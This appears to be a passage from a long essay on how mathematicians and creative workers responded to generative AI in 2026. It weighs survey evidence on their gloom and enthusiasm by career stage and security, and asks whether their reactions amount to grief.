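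American respondents also had reasons for gloom unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists in March 2025, after the US government began to change how it funded science. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had thought so six months earlier. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) adds that about a third of those who had once expected an academic career no longer did. In mathematics, Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* described "devastating" cuts by the National Science Foundation, the subject's main US funder, and reported that the American Mathematical Society had offered $1 million in emergency grants.

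The two surveys' career figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts people who moved from "likely" to "unlikely" and the other counts any decline. But the biomedical survey shows how quickly young scientists can lose confidence in academia for reasons other than AI. Woodruff's team asked about changes over the last couple of months, and most respondents would already have known about cuts that began in 2025. That makes AI the more likely cause of the recent decline, especially as 76.3% blamed it for making tenure harder to get. However, the question about staying in academia doesn't mention AI, so respondents could have had any reason in mind.

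Both surveys also relied on memory. People who are miserable in October may remember August as happier than it was, which exaggerates the fall.

Participation was voluntary, and the MIT students warn that their sample does not represent all mathematicians. It contains fewer than five people per institution on average, and probably many more from MIT, where the questionnaire started. Self-selection could have inflated the 69.9% considerably. If people whose chances of staying had fallen were three times as likely as everyone else to reply, the true share would be about 44%. It would take a much stronger bias to reverse the direction of the result. People with falling hopes would have to have replied at nearly eight times the rate of those with rising hopes for the two groups to be equally common among young mathematicians.

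### What mathematicians said before the summer

Mathematicians in the earliest interview study were much calmer. For *The Social Proof* (dsleo, 2025), a blogger trained in mathematics spent 2025 talking to 30 mathematicians, from PhD students to emeritus professors, about how they worked. They were using AI to find papers, type up notes and sometimes prove a technical lemma, a small statement needed on the way to a larger result. The blogger called this the "delegation of friction". Early in the year, the typical reaction was to dismiss AI as slop, but by December it was to accept, without much enthusiasm, that AI was useful for some chores.

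Several of the interviewees' complaints now seem dated. Thomas Bitoun used Google's Gemini to find a reference that experts had been unable to give him, but the same answer also included a made-up reference. Paul Bourgade, who edits a leading journal of probability, was receiving AI-generated papers that were either trivial or wildly speculative. None were publishable, though he expected that to change "one day".

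Worry about priority was part of a mathematician's job long before AI models could prove anything. Samuel Le Fourn, a number theorist, said in an interview that he constantly feared somebody had already proved his results decades earlier. A good search tool relieves this fear, which helps to explain why mathematicians first took to AI for search.

Only two of the dozen interview prompts concerned AI or automation, and both were about practical experience, such as the last time a task had seemed tedious enough for a machine. The rest covered notes, collaboration and searching the literature. The interviews were not designed to find out how mathematicians felt about their future, so a young interviewee who was terrified of being replaced might never have had a reason to mention it. Most of the mathematicians dsleo names also worked in France, where the job market differs from the American one.

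Opinions from early 2026 were similarly calm but came with more warnings. In February, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as believing that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, agreed about the present but was less sure that it would last. He noted that a few months earlier he would have said that AI had never proved a new theorem.

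In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, written in March, the PhD student seewoo5 (2026) told others at the same stage not to worry too much, but added that this answer might be out of date for anyone reading after March 2026. In May, Pavel Etingof, a professor at MIT, wrote a guide for students, *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026). He reported that some of his colleagues refused to use AI on ethical grounds or doubted that it was any good, some were jubilant, and others were afraid that nobody would need them any more. He recommended making the most of the software to learn more mathematics.

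### Philadelphia in July

Many of the 20 or more mathematicians who talked to Understanding AI at the July congress expected AI to keep helping them. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal there, thought people would supply new theories and ideas while AI handled technical details. He expected mathematicians to count more of their work as technical detail as the models improved, and to enjoy the subject as much as before. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said people felt less threatened by AI as a search engine than by AI that proved theorems.

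Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, was using AI more heavily than anyone else the reporter met. Without it, he might have had to read a 500-page textbook to learn whether an unfamiliar technique would help him. With it, he could find the right pages, and he felt "more focused, more motivated" when he read them. He paid $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, about what the heaviest spenders in the MIT survey paid. He wanted it to work on his ideas, not replace them.

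But Avigad also observed that mathematicians early in their careers were generally more anxious because they were less established. If he is right, any group with many professors will sound more cheerful than a group of students and postdocs, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

The congress also took place within days of the Jacobian counterexample but before OpenAI's ten results of 1 August. One of these showed that a "nonsofic group" exists, settling an algebra question dating from 1999. In *Mathematicians need to act*, a PhD student who blogs as tasmin writes that she had known the problem since her undergraduate days and heard the news in a text message from a friend. She was shocked, then angry, and urged mathematicians to stop collaborating with AI companies for the foreseeable future.

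By the end of August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had quoted Jacob Tsimerman, the medallist who had joined OpenAI, as saying that mathematicians had no consensus about what they wanted. In September, the Navier–Stokes proof appeared and 25 Fields medallists issued a protest, which Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, took as a sign of growing alarm. DeepTech reports that more than 7,200 mathematicians signed the protest within days. That is far more than any survey has reached, but a signature shows only that someone agreed with a text about the conduct of AI companies, not whether they were frightened or used AI every day.

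### The 100+ reactions

Two days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, Proofs and Prompts, a website run by mathematicians, began collecting short responses for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). It accepted them for a week. The hosts wanted a record of the community's "gut feeling". They published each response under its writer's name, without affiliation or career stage, to make clear that everyone was in the same situation.

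The first six responses all describe shock or upheaval, and none expresses only pleasure. Tim Santens found the results "almost unbelievable" and had thought one of them "complete science fiction". Several people sent Xiaolei Wu the same file, and he found "almost all the major open problems in my field" in its pages on group theory. He had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

Roman Sauer was "stunned" by an OpenAI model's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as they could be, and he called the solutions deeply creative. The model had applied one of his favourite techniques, which he had used to move questions about curved spaces into another branch of mathematics. He concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what they do, because retreating to whatever still looks uniquely human would leave them with a shrinking role.

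Nicholas Williams felt that the ability to solve problems was ceasing to distinguish mathematicians from other people, and that this was sad for those who like solving them. Henry Bradford reported "disorientation and bewilderment" and worried most about whether bright young people would still put in the years of effort the subject demands. Henry Wilton was angrier. He compared the release to a tsunami and accused OpenAI of washing away the community's structures for financial gain, partly because it had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its model failed.

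These responses are vivid, but they are weak evidence of how common each feeling was. Nobody has tallied them. People wrote them within days of a shock, when indifferent mathematicians had no reason to write, and signed their names, which may have restrained anyone who was delighted or in despair. The hosts left out career stage, which was kind but prevents readers from checking whether younger mathematicians were more upset than older ones.

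Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol set out to supply that kind of background with *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026), which invited mathematicians to answer 6 or 14 open questions, including some about their jobs and economic circumstances. He posts the answers word for word, under a name or anonymously as each person prefers. He said from the start that it would not be a rigorous survey, and he has produced no totals. One reader replied that an anonymous multiple-choice survey would be more useful, with charts by career stage, country and home ownership. Hagen understood that others were planning a similar survey with help from social scientists.

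An opinion platform that opened to mathematicians in the autumn comes closer. As theHigherGeometer (2026) described it on 16 November, participants must have published an article in a mathematics journal in the last five years. They prove this by signing in with ORCID, a registry of researcher IDs, or by asking a moderator to check. They then use an anonymous link to rate statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Anyone who rates a statement can see how the others voted once at least five people have rated it.

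The platform has not yet produced published results to compare with the MIT survey. Any future results will need careful reading. The rule about articles keeps out impostors, but it also excludes some of the people with the most to lose, students who have finished a thesis and are waiting for a journal to accept their first paper. Participants can also write new statements for others to rate and skip any they don't care for, so different groups of people may rate each one.

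### Did the mood darken?

No one has asked the same sample of mathematicians the same question at two different times. The 2025 interviewees included emeritus professors and talked about their working habits. At the congress, prominent professors and some students talked about the near future of their own research. The MIT survey covered only students and postdocs, and its questions were about jobs. Because the people and topics differed, these three studies would probably have shown increasing gloom even if no mathematician had changed their mind all year.

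Attitudes do differ by seniority. In September, two days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Baker (2026) called AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. He had used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. But he also compared the technology to nuclear weapons, and wanted mathematicians to protect what matters before AI destroys it. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that established mathematicians at a November panel at MIT discussed new opportunities as well as threats. Unlike Woodruff, who was at the same university, they did not need to find a first job.

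Seniority can't explain everything, though. The MIT survey asked the same people about their chances of staying at two dates, relying on memory, and almost eight times as many reported a fall as a rise. Comparing only young mathematicians also suggests a change. In March a PhD student was telling others not to worry too much, and in July Neckrasov felt more motivated. By October, according to Alex Kontorovich in *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), PhD students were hearing from social media, each other and some famous professors that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they could. Kontorovich disagrees and expects people to keep earning a living from mathematics. That month Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged tenured colleagues to read an anonymous student's post about who would become the next mathematicians. He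 wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026) that many students thought the same way.

Some of the change may therefore have spread from person to person. A student who hears every week that the profession is finished will probably rate her own chances lower, whether or not AI has affected her thesis.

Among senior mathematicians, the clearest comparison is between what Etingof wrote about AI in May and what he wrote in October. In May he advised students on using a new tool. On 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its manuscripts, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) still called the growth of knowledge "extremely exciting" in *Mathematics of the Future*, but they wrote that it came at "a steep price" and that mathematicians could no longer work in the old way even if AI stopped improving that day. Etingof now thought that hiring,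 training and publication all had to change. This comparison covers only one person, who had a co-author the second time. Also on 5 October, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported grief and anger in the profession.

Events had also undermined the reasons the calmer mathematicians gave for their optimism. Hairer felt safe in February because he had not seen a model produce a new idea. Many people at the July congress expected AI to fill in details while humans did the creative part. But by October Sauer, an expert in the relevant field, was calling a model's solutions deeply creative.

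So the mood probably darkened between July and October, most clearly among students and postdocs in the United States. It is unknown by how much, and there is too little evidence about senior mathematicians to say whether most of them became gloomier. The MIT survey came out three weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its figures may already be out of date. Woodruff's team could check by sending the same questions to the same universities again.

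## Who is enthusiastic, and what sets them apart?

Some mathematicians stayed cheerful through the autumn of 2026. On 1 October, about three weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, Kevin Buzzard wrote in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that he was "extremely excited" about the future of mathematics and woke up feeling that way every morning. Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Less than a month earlier, he had announced on the same blog that Anthropic had beaten him to it. He was enthusiastic even though AI had affected his own work, and he knew that many of his colleagues were upset.

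Some people who welcome generative AI are glad to have the answers it finds. Others like its help with their own work, or use it to make things they could not have made before.

### Answers, help and new kinds of work

Yang-Hui He, a mathematician and physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, said in Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?* that the prospect of an AI breakthrough didn't worry him, since he had no need to prove the theorems himself: "I just want to know the answers." He compared mathematics to the music of Bach, which can move him all day long although he didn't compose it.

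This attitude probably comes more easily to mathematicians than to artists. A proof that settles an old question helps everyone who wondered about it, no matter who finds it, but few illustrators have waited years for a particular picture. Among the youngest UK creatives in the DIGIT Lab survey, only one in ten saw genuine creative value in machine-made work.

Even someone who mainly wants answers can feel uneasy about where they come from. According to Physics World, Yang-Hui He had promoted machine learning to his colleagues since 2017 but began to worry about generative AI in particular, because it did mathematics so well without understanding it. "Where is our place?" he asked at a panel discussion.

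Vasiliy Neckrasov, the graduate student at Brandeis, hopes AI will help him work through his own ideas faster, but would not want it to replace them. He told Understanding AI that he pictures the project and the methods it will need before he asks AI to prove anything. He then tells the model which papers to read and which approach to follow, and leaves it to fill in the details. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT more narrowly, to construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules) with special properties that his research required. He thought the example would have been very difficult to find otherwise, but it was one part of a larger project.

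Baker values AI most for helping him understand mathematical ideas that interest him, which he considers the purpose of mathematics. He also calls AI an amazing writing tool, though he wrote his post without it because he finds writing the old-fashioned way refreshing.

Artists describe similar uses. Among the arts graduates in the film that Creative Bloq reviewed, an architect generates 3D models from drawings and a graphic designer turns small images into large backdrops. But artists who work faster may end up with more work. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), 46% of respondents had seen job opportunities increase, yet nearly three in four worried that bosses and clients would demand more than anyone could produce, even with AI.

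In its June survey, Adobe found no tendency for artists to give AI the dull parts of the job and keep the enjoyable ones. Of the professionals who brainstorm as part of their work, 54% found it very enjoyable and 83% used AI for it. Of those who organise files, only 23% found it very enjoyable and 65% used AI for it. Perhaps AI gives people more ideas to play with, so they can use it for brainstorming and still enjoy the work.

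Other artists treat generative AI as a new medium. Cosmo Wenman made images in Midjourney with three blind researchers, and Lovato and colleagues quote him describing the technology as "essentially moveable type for visual rhetoric". Refik Anadol trained a model on the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York to make *Unsupervised*, which the museum showed on a giant screen in 2022. In 2021, the musician Holly Herndon and her partner Mat Dryhurst released Holly+, a model of Herndon's voice that other people can sing through. The novelist Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about 5% of her book was copied word for word from ChatGPT, which she used for the replies of an AI in the story.

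For artists like these, a better model doesn't necessarily mean a stronger competitor. An illustrator who paints book covers competes with software that makes book covers. Herndon gave strangers the means to make songs in her voice, and nobody had been selling them such songs before. Yang-Hui He also found a new kind of work, in mathematics. In 2017 he fed a primitive neural network data about Calabi–Yau manifolds, the high-dimensional shapes that string theorists study, and to his surprise it predicted some of their features very accurately. He has since asked mathematicians in one field after another whether they have data with a hidden structure.

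New kinds of work also attract new people. Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) distinguishes established creatives, who add AI to a craft they already practise, from newcomers, who use it to enter one. The newcomers are understandably enthusiastic, but we can't learn much from their enthusiasm about how established creatives feel.

### The pragmatic middle

Many users like what AI does for them without being enthusiasts. They make up most of the "pragmatic middle", the 41% of respondents Adobe places between its enthusiasts and sceptics. In this group, 79% said AI made their work more efficient and 67% said it made their work better. Only 27% were excited about it, and 51% described themselves as mostly open but not convinced.

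People can benefit from a tool without looking forward to what it will do next. Nearly all of this group find AI useful, though nearly three quarters are not excited. Adobe counts these people as undecided, but they may already have a settled opinion of AI and no feelings about it, as most people do with their email software.

### Career stage

Adobe found that enthusiasm among US creative professionals peaked in mid-career.

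| Years in the profession | Excited about AI | Use AI daily | Strongly agree that AI is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 39% | 18% | 22% |
| 3–5 | 51% | 35% | 25% |
| 6–9 | 54% | 47% | 20% |
| 10 or more | 49% | 39% | 17% |

Adobe suggests that people with a stable career and an established way of working find it easier to fit AI into their work. This is plausible, but the peak in excitement may not be real. The percentages are consistent with groups of 41, 132, 140 and 90 people, so the newcomers' 39% would be just 16 people. With groups that small, the difference between 39% and 54% could well be chance, though the difference in daily use is too large for that.

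Other evidence makes it more likely that people early in their careers are warier. Lovato and colleagues found that artists aged 18 to 29 were more likely than others to see AI as a threat to art workers, and those aged 30 to 49 were more likely to call it a positive development. In mathematics, the students and postdocs in the MIT survey were very gloomy, while Baker has tenure.

Unfamiliarity can't be the main reason some young creatives resist AI. In Envato's survey, reported in Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art*, more than half of the youngest creatives used AI every day, but only 37% felt very prepared for a future with it. DIGIT Lab found that two thirds of young UK creatives used AI tools and 52% trusted them. Some of the 18- to 24-year-olds in Adobe's survey explained their resistance. Several objected to the use of artists' work without permission, and one said that AI often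 skips the mistakes "where most of my growth happens". The need to learn from mistakes is a stronger reason to avoid AI for a beginner than for someone with 20 years of experience.

Excitement varies more among older people. It fell to 45% among US professionals aged 45 to 54 and 32% among those 55 and over, but was 73% among creators aged 45 and over. People who start a video channel at 50 are unusually open to new technology, so the creators' figure probably reflects who becomes a creator at that age.

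### Money, contracts and materials

Creative Bloq's account of the arts graduates' film mentions a possible divide in who adopts AI, with adoption more likely among people who can, in the film's words, "afford the risk", but gives no figure. Joanna Woronkowicz, who worked on the research, and her team say such people might have "the time, trust, training, and work conditions to make AI useful". One creative director's advertising agency employs somebody full time to keep up with AI and teach the others, while a freelance illustrator has to keep up in the evenings, unpaid.

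People with little money may adopt AI without being enthusiastic about it, because they feel they can't afford not to. *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) describes creative professionals who are exhausted, anxious about their future and using AI tools they don't trust. Financial security might therefore predict enthusiasm better than it predicts use, but none of these surveys compares artists' savings or income with how they feel about AI.

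In Adobe's survey, excitement about AI was higher in countries where more professionals were optimistic about their careers. In the US, 84% were optimistic about their careers and 50% were excited about AI, compared with 67% and 36% in the UK and 41% and 30% in Japan. Three countries are weak evidence, though, and people may be optimistic about their careers because they like AI.

Generative AI seems to leave freelancers worse off than employees. Queen Mary University of London's *Key Findings*, from a survey of creative workers, reports that it is affecting freelancers and the self-employed disproportionately, and that women report more negative effects than men. Even among employees, only a few reported improvements. These findings describe effects on people's work, and their attitudes to AI may not match exactly.

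US creators who earned money from their work, a largely self-employed group, were the most enthusiastic in Adobe's sample, with 63% excited about AI compared with 50% of creative professionals. Who they sell to may explain this better than whether they are self-employed. A creator who sells to an audience keeps the savings when AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but a freelancer who sells illustrations to companies may lose the commission because the client can use the same software.

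Whether artists work in physical or digital media predicts their enthusiasm for AI less well than one might expect. Creative Bloq reports that arts graduates used AI more if their work already depended on digital tools, but using it more does not mean they liked it more. *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson, 2025) describes sculptors and craftspeople as much less likely to see AI as a positive development, and photographers and designers as more favourable. But in the statistical analysis behind that summary, the only medium that stood out clearly was that of "makers", a group of five people.

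Digital artists can also be hostile to AI. Designers were the most sceptical profession in the DIGIT Lab survey. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 81% of them believed AI dulled creativity, compared with 63% of writers and journalists, though the survey probably included few designers. The 3D artists in Poliigon's survey worked entirely on computers but still avoided image generators. AI fits easily into a digital artist's work, and for the same reason her client may be able to do without her. Hyperallergic reports that a motion graphics designer in the arts graduates' film was certain he would lose his job, while the performers in it hoped AI would send audiences back to live shows.

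### Do enthusiasts simply have less to lose?

A sceptic could explain most of these patterns by saying that people welcome AI when it can't hurt them. Tenured professors can enjoy a machine that proves theorems because the university will pay them anyway. Adobe describes the most successful adopters in similar terms, as people with enough experience, stability or financial incentive to use AI "without feeling displaced by it".

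"Less to lose" can mean either that a person's job is secure or that they have invested little in the skill that AI replaces. Security fits the evidence better, because beginners have invested the least and seem to be the least keen. But the two may both matter, in which case enthusiasm would peak in mid-career, when people have become secure but have not yet spent 20 years perfecting a technique. The differences in Adobe's table are too small to show whether this is right.

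An experiment provides some evidence that skilled artists do have more to lose. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to make two illustrations each. Among artists who worked without AI both times, those who did well on the first illustration tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who used AI for the second, the correlation was only 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If AI makes drawing skill matter less to the result, the artists who draw best lose part of their advantage and would probably resent it.

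But several mathematicians don't fit the sceptic's explanation. Neckrasov has no permanent job and was one of the most enthusiastic users in Philadelphia. Buzzard kept his salary but lost a race he had spent years on. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist in a very secure position, has said he will not use AI.

David Bessis feels excited and vindicated by AI, but also puzzled, worried, sad and more troubled than he expected. He became known for solving the K(π,1) conjecture for a class of geometric objects. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he argues that mathematicians reward the wrong thing, and that the David who solved the problem was a "social parasite" on the better mathematician who had invented the definitions. He should therefore have little to lose from AI that makes theorems easy to produce, since it would prove him right. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) also mixes excitement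 with grief, and expresses a love of staring at a blank sheet of paper and exploring the unknown "by only using your mind".

Job security therefore seems to make enthusiasm easier, but it isn't enough to produce it. The sceptic's explanation is also about motives, and enthusiasts with safe jobs can still be right about how useful AI is to them. Their security matters more when they predict how their students will fare.

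### Does using AI make people like it?

Enthusiasts often reply that the critics haven't really tried generative AI. Use and approval are indeed strongly associated. In Adobe's survey, 47% of the "AI champions" used AI daily, compared with 4% of the "deliberate skeptics". Lovato and colleagues found that artists who had made art with AI were less likely to see it as a threat and more likely to call it a positive development.

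All of these are cross-sectional surveys, which question each person once. Such a survey can't show whether use leads to liking or liking leads to use. Suppose that 100 illustrators answer one. Of the 50 who use AI, 35 like it, and of the 50 who don't, only 15 do. Two quite different histories could have led to these answers:

- At first, 30 of the illustrators liked AI. Half of them worked for a studio that bought the software and half for a studio that didn't. Using it then won over another 20 people at the first studio.
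- Fifty illustrators liked AI from the start and nobody ever changed their mind. Of those who liked it, 35 took it up, as did 15 who disliked it but whose boss insisted.

Both histories produce the same survey results, but giving AI to the other studio would probably create more enthusiasts in the first history and would create none in the second.

Some other factor could also cause both use and liking. An artist in a secure job, for example, may have time to learn the software and little reason to fear it. Trying AI could even make artists like it less while current users still appear to like it more, because artists who hate it and give it up would count as non-users. Asking whether someone has *ever* used AI, as Lovato's team did, reduces this last problem but not the others, because people who expected to hate it may never have tried it.

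Adobe calls one of its groups "enthusiastic converts" and says their support appears to come "through experience rather than instinct". But a single survey can't measure a change in their views. Most of the game developers who used generative AI in 2026 did not think it was good for their industry, so using it doesn't guarantee approval.

A better test would give AI to some artists at random. Those with and without it should then start with similar opinions, incomes and skills, so any later difference in how much they liked AI would be due to having access to it. Chen and colleagues ran almost this experiment in 2024. All their artists made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 of them could use an image generator and a randomly chosen group of 51 could not. The group without AI was needed because people might work faster the second time anyway. The artists had up to 150 minutes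 for each picture, and the best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

Only 79% of the artists who had access to the generator used it. Because artists chose whether to use it, the researchers measured the average effect on working time by comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, rather than users with everyone else. Access made artists stop 24 minutes sooner on average. Those who used the generator reached a quality in 15 minutes that had previously taken them an hour, but they then improved slowly, and many stopped after about an hour. The average quality of the finished pictures hardly changed.

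Chen's team interprets this as a loss of motivation. That need not mean that the artists enjoyed the work less or cared less about the result. With or without AI, they tended to stop when another quarter of an hour no longer improved the picture much, and with AI they got there sooner. The experiment measured effort and quality, not liking. If the team had also asked the artists what they thought of AI before the first picture and again after the second, it could have tested the enthusiasts' reply directly, at least for a first afternoon with a new tool. (A few months of use might have a different effect.)

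### Expecting AI to win without welcoming it

Jacob Tsimerman expects more from AI than most enthusiasts, and he is not happy about it. At a press conference in Philadelphia on 23 July 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, he announced he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to steer people into AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. He wanted mathematicians to "grapple with" the prospect of AI overtaking them.

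Tsimerman took a job at an AI company at least partly out of worry, so the move isn't necessarily a sign of enthusiasm. Someone who thinks AI will become extremely capable has more reason to work on making it safe. He encouraged students to engage with AI because it would be a big part of their world, but someone who regretted the change could give the same advice. He said of the profession, "I don't think it'll exist the way it exists right now."

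Yu Deng, who was on the same panel as Tsimerman and had just won the same medal, gave an optimistic answer to the same student's question about the future. Career stage and prestige can't account for the difference between them, but their forecasts can explain at least part of it. Deng expected AI to leave the theories and ideas to people, and other mathematicians at the congress told the reporter that it would not be good at building theories. Tsimerman doubted this, pointing out that people had said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research.

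Optimism like Deng's could therefore fade if AI starts to supply the ideas as well. Yang-Hui He's pleasure in knowing the answers does not depend on AI staying weak. Buzzard's excitement apparently does not either, since it continued after the Navier–Stokes proof and after he lost his own race.

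## What is being grieved, and is it grief?

Kevin Buzzard began the October essay on Xena about his excitement with the colleagues who did not share it. He sorted them by the five stages of grief that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed in 1969: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He thought the first four were easy to find among mathematicians.

Buzzard put the Association for Human Mathematics under denial. Its members promise not to publish AI-generated work, and can also pledge not to use AI in their research at all. Peter Scholze, a prominent member, told a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that he would "die on that hill". Buzzard's example of anger was Vladimir Lazić of Saarland University, who has written several attacks on the use of AI in mathematics. His example of bargaining was the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a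 committee of senior mathematicians. On 29 September it had asked AI companies to stop testing private models on advanced problems, and suggested that they help pay for people to understand the results.

His examples of depression came from people he knew. A specialist in fluids found the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing", and a postdoc was thinking of leaving research. A PhD student had been stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it on the first attempt, and the student then wondered what the point of it all was.

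Buzzard did not mean the list as a criticism, and he expected some of the people on it to insist that they were not grieving. Scholze could fairly object to at least the word "denial". On the same panel he discussed elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study. Two people had explained their record-breaking curve geometrically, but the newer curves that beat it came with only equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really," he said. He accepts that the new curves exist but complains that nobody understands them any better.

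Two days earlier, Omer Reingold, a theoretical computer scientist who writes for a Stanford blog, had used the same stages to make a sterner argument. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), he wrote that mathematicians had moved past denial and were now in some combination of anger, bargaining and depression. He said junior mathematicians had every right to take their time, but told senior ones, himself included, to "snap out of it."

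### Do people grieve in stages?

Grief probably doesn't follow Kübler-Ross's five stages, or at least not in a fixed order. She based the stages on interviews with dying patients and made bereavement a main subject only decades later. By then she was warning readers that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief". Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021) review the criticism that followed in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*. One study found that people's wellbeing after a loss went up and down instead of progressing, and other researchers disputed that everyone eventually reaches acceptance. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* cites the grief scholar Charles Corr's view that people jump between the five responses and sometimes have several at once.

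Most of the public still believes in the stages. In a survey that Avis and colleagues cite, 68% of the general public and 46% of mental health professionals thought it definitely or probably true that grief runs through a predictable series of stages from denial to acceptance. *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs* reports a figure of 94.8% in an Italian sample of teachers, health and social care workers and members of the public. This belief can do harm, because bereaved people who skip a stage may think they are grieving incorrectly, and their relatives may offer the wrong kind of help.

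Buzzard's four headings may be useful as a list of moods, but they don't predict what anyone will feel next. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the journalist Derek Thompson for *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026) that he was "discombobulated" on some days and "exhilarated" on others, and that he also felt "enormous grief".

The mathematicians resemble Kübler-Ross's original patients in one respect. The patients faced a loss that had not fully happened, and much of what mathematicians fear, such as the end of hiring, has not happened yet either.

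### Loss without a death

Researchers now use the word "grief" for more than bereavement. *Non-death loss and GenAI* defines it as a response to losing something a person values, which can be a relationship or even a symbol. *Chronic pain and unrecognized grief* describes it as a loss of life possibilities. Someone who becomes chronically ill may grieve for the life they had expected, and so could a student who had expected to spend forty years proving theorems. But these definitions also cover rather minor disappointments, so meeting them doesn't show that a person is suffering badly.

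Two narrower ideas fit the mathematicians better than the stages of grief do. The psychologist Pauline Boss introduced the term "ambiguous loss". *Total pain in the indirect victims of the desaparecidos* quotes her definition: "an unclear loss—a loved one missing either physically or psychologically". For example, a soldier may be missing in action while his family still thinks of him as present, or a parent with severe dementia may be physically there but psychologically gone. Boss wanted people to understand the resulting distress as a reaction to a difficult situation, not a personal weakness.

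*Animal ethical mourning* extends the second kind to things other than people. A forest that has lost most of its species is still standing, but someone who loved it may feel that its essence has gone. Mathematics in late 2026 is similar. The departments, seminars and journals remain, and there are more theorems than ever, so a mathematician who feels that something has gone has trouble identifying what it is.

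*Families' Experiences Living with Acquired Brain Injury* says that an ambiguous loss gets more stressful the longer it stays unresolved. The year's results kept coming, so it was hard for anyone to take stock and adjust. On 24 November, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a post called *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He wrote that he doesn't even like alcohol much, but "can you blame me?"

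The other idea is "disenfranchised grief", which the gerontologist Kenneth Doka introduced in 1989. *A Theoretical Study of the Hidden Wounds of War* defines it as grief over a loss that other people don't recognise or support, or that the mourner has to keep private. Others may not recognise the mourner's relationship to what is gone, or may not count it as a loss at all. Strogatz seems to have met the second reaction. He told Thompson that outsiders deride mathematicians as "guild protectors" and tell them to "Suck it up".

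Still, famous mathematicians received much public sympathy in 2026, including long articles about their tears. Doka's idea probably applies better to people nobody interviewed, such as a student who drops out or an illustrator whose clients stop calling, one by one. Nobody holds a ceremony for them, and they can't name the day the loss happened.

*Caregivers' Grief in Acquired Non-death Interpersonal Loss (NoDIL)* criticises Boss's theory for paying too little attention to what has been lost, as opposed to who. That gap matters for generative AI because nobody has died or disappeared. The question is what people have lost, and they give very different answers.

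### What mathematicians miss

Aaronson misses being needed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, he wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", though he might still do so for enjoyment or to teach somebody something. He also no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers, and his 13-year-old daughter had joked that she had perhaps two weeks left to become a mathematician.

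Nicholas Williams described a more limited loss, that of problem-solving as the mark of a mathematician. In his response on Proofs and Prompts, he pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are, and he still regarded human understanding as the goal.

Kirwin Hampshire, who describes himself as an "embryonic" mathematician, wrote *The Dark Night of Mathematics* during what he called a spiritual crisis in the summer of 2026. He sees discovering new mathematics as one way people have encountered the divine. Learning old mathematics can offer some of this too, he thinks, but only because the reader follows a path another person once found. He calls mathematics "Talmudic", a conversation that has gone on for thousands of years.

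When people told Hampshire that mathematicians could still explain, teach and appreciate AI's proofs, he replied with a thought experiment about an author who is forbidden to write but may interpret and praise other people's books. "Do you think they'd snap?" he asks. The comparison is unfair in one way, since nobody has forbidden mathematicians to look for proofs. Another of his examples is closer, because the author can still write but has little apparent reason to. In that example, a demonic librarian reads her mind as she begins a story, completes it in a million ways and publishes the best.

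Strogatz's loss is similar but less mystical. His voice broke as he told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. He feels Archimedes was writing to people like him. A proof by AI ends a search that many generations shared, even if everyone is glad to have the answer. Windows on Theory puts more weight on the daily work, arguing that nobody would stay in the profession without finding doing mathematics satisfying.

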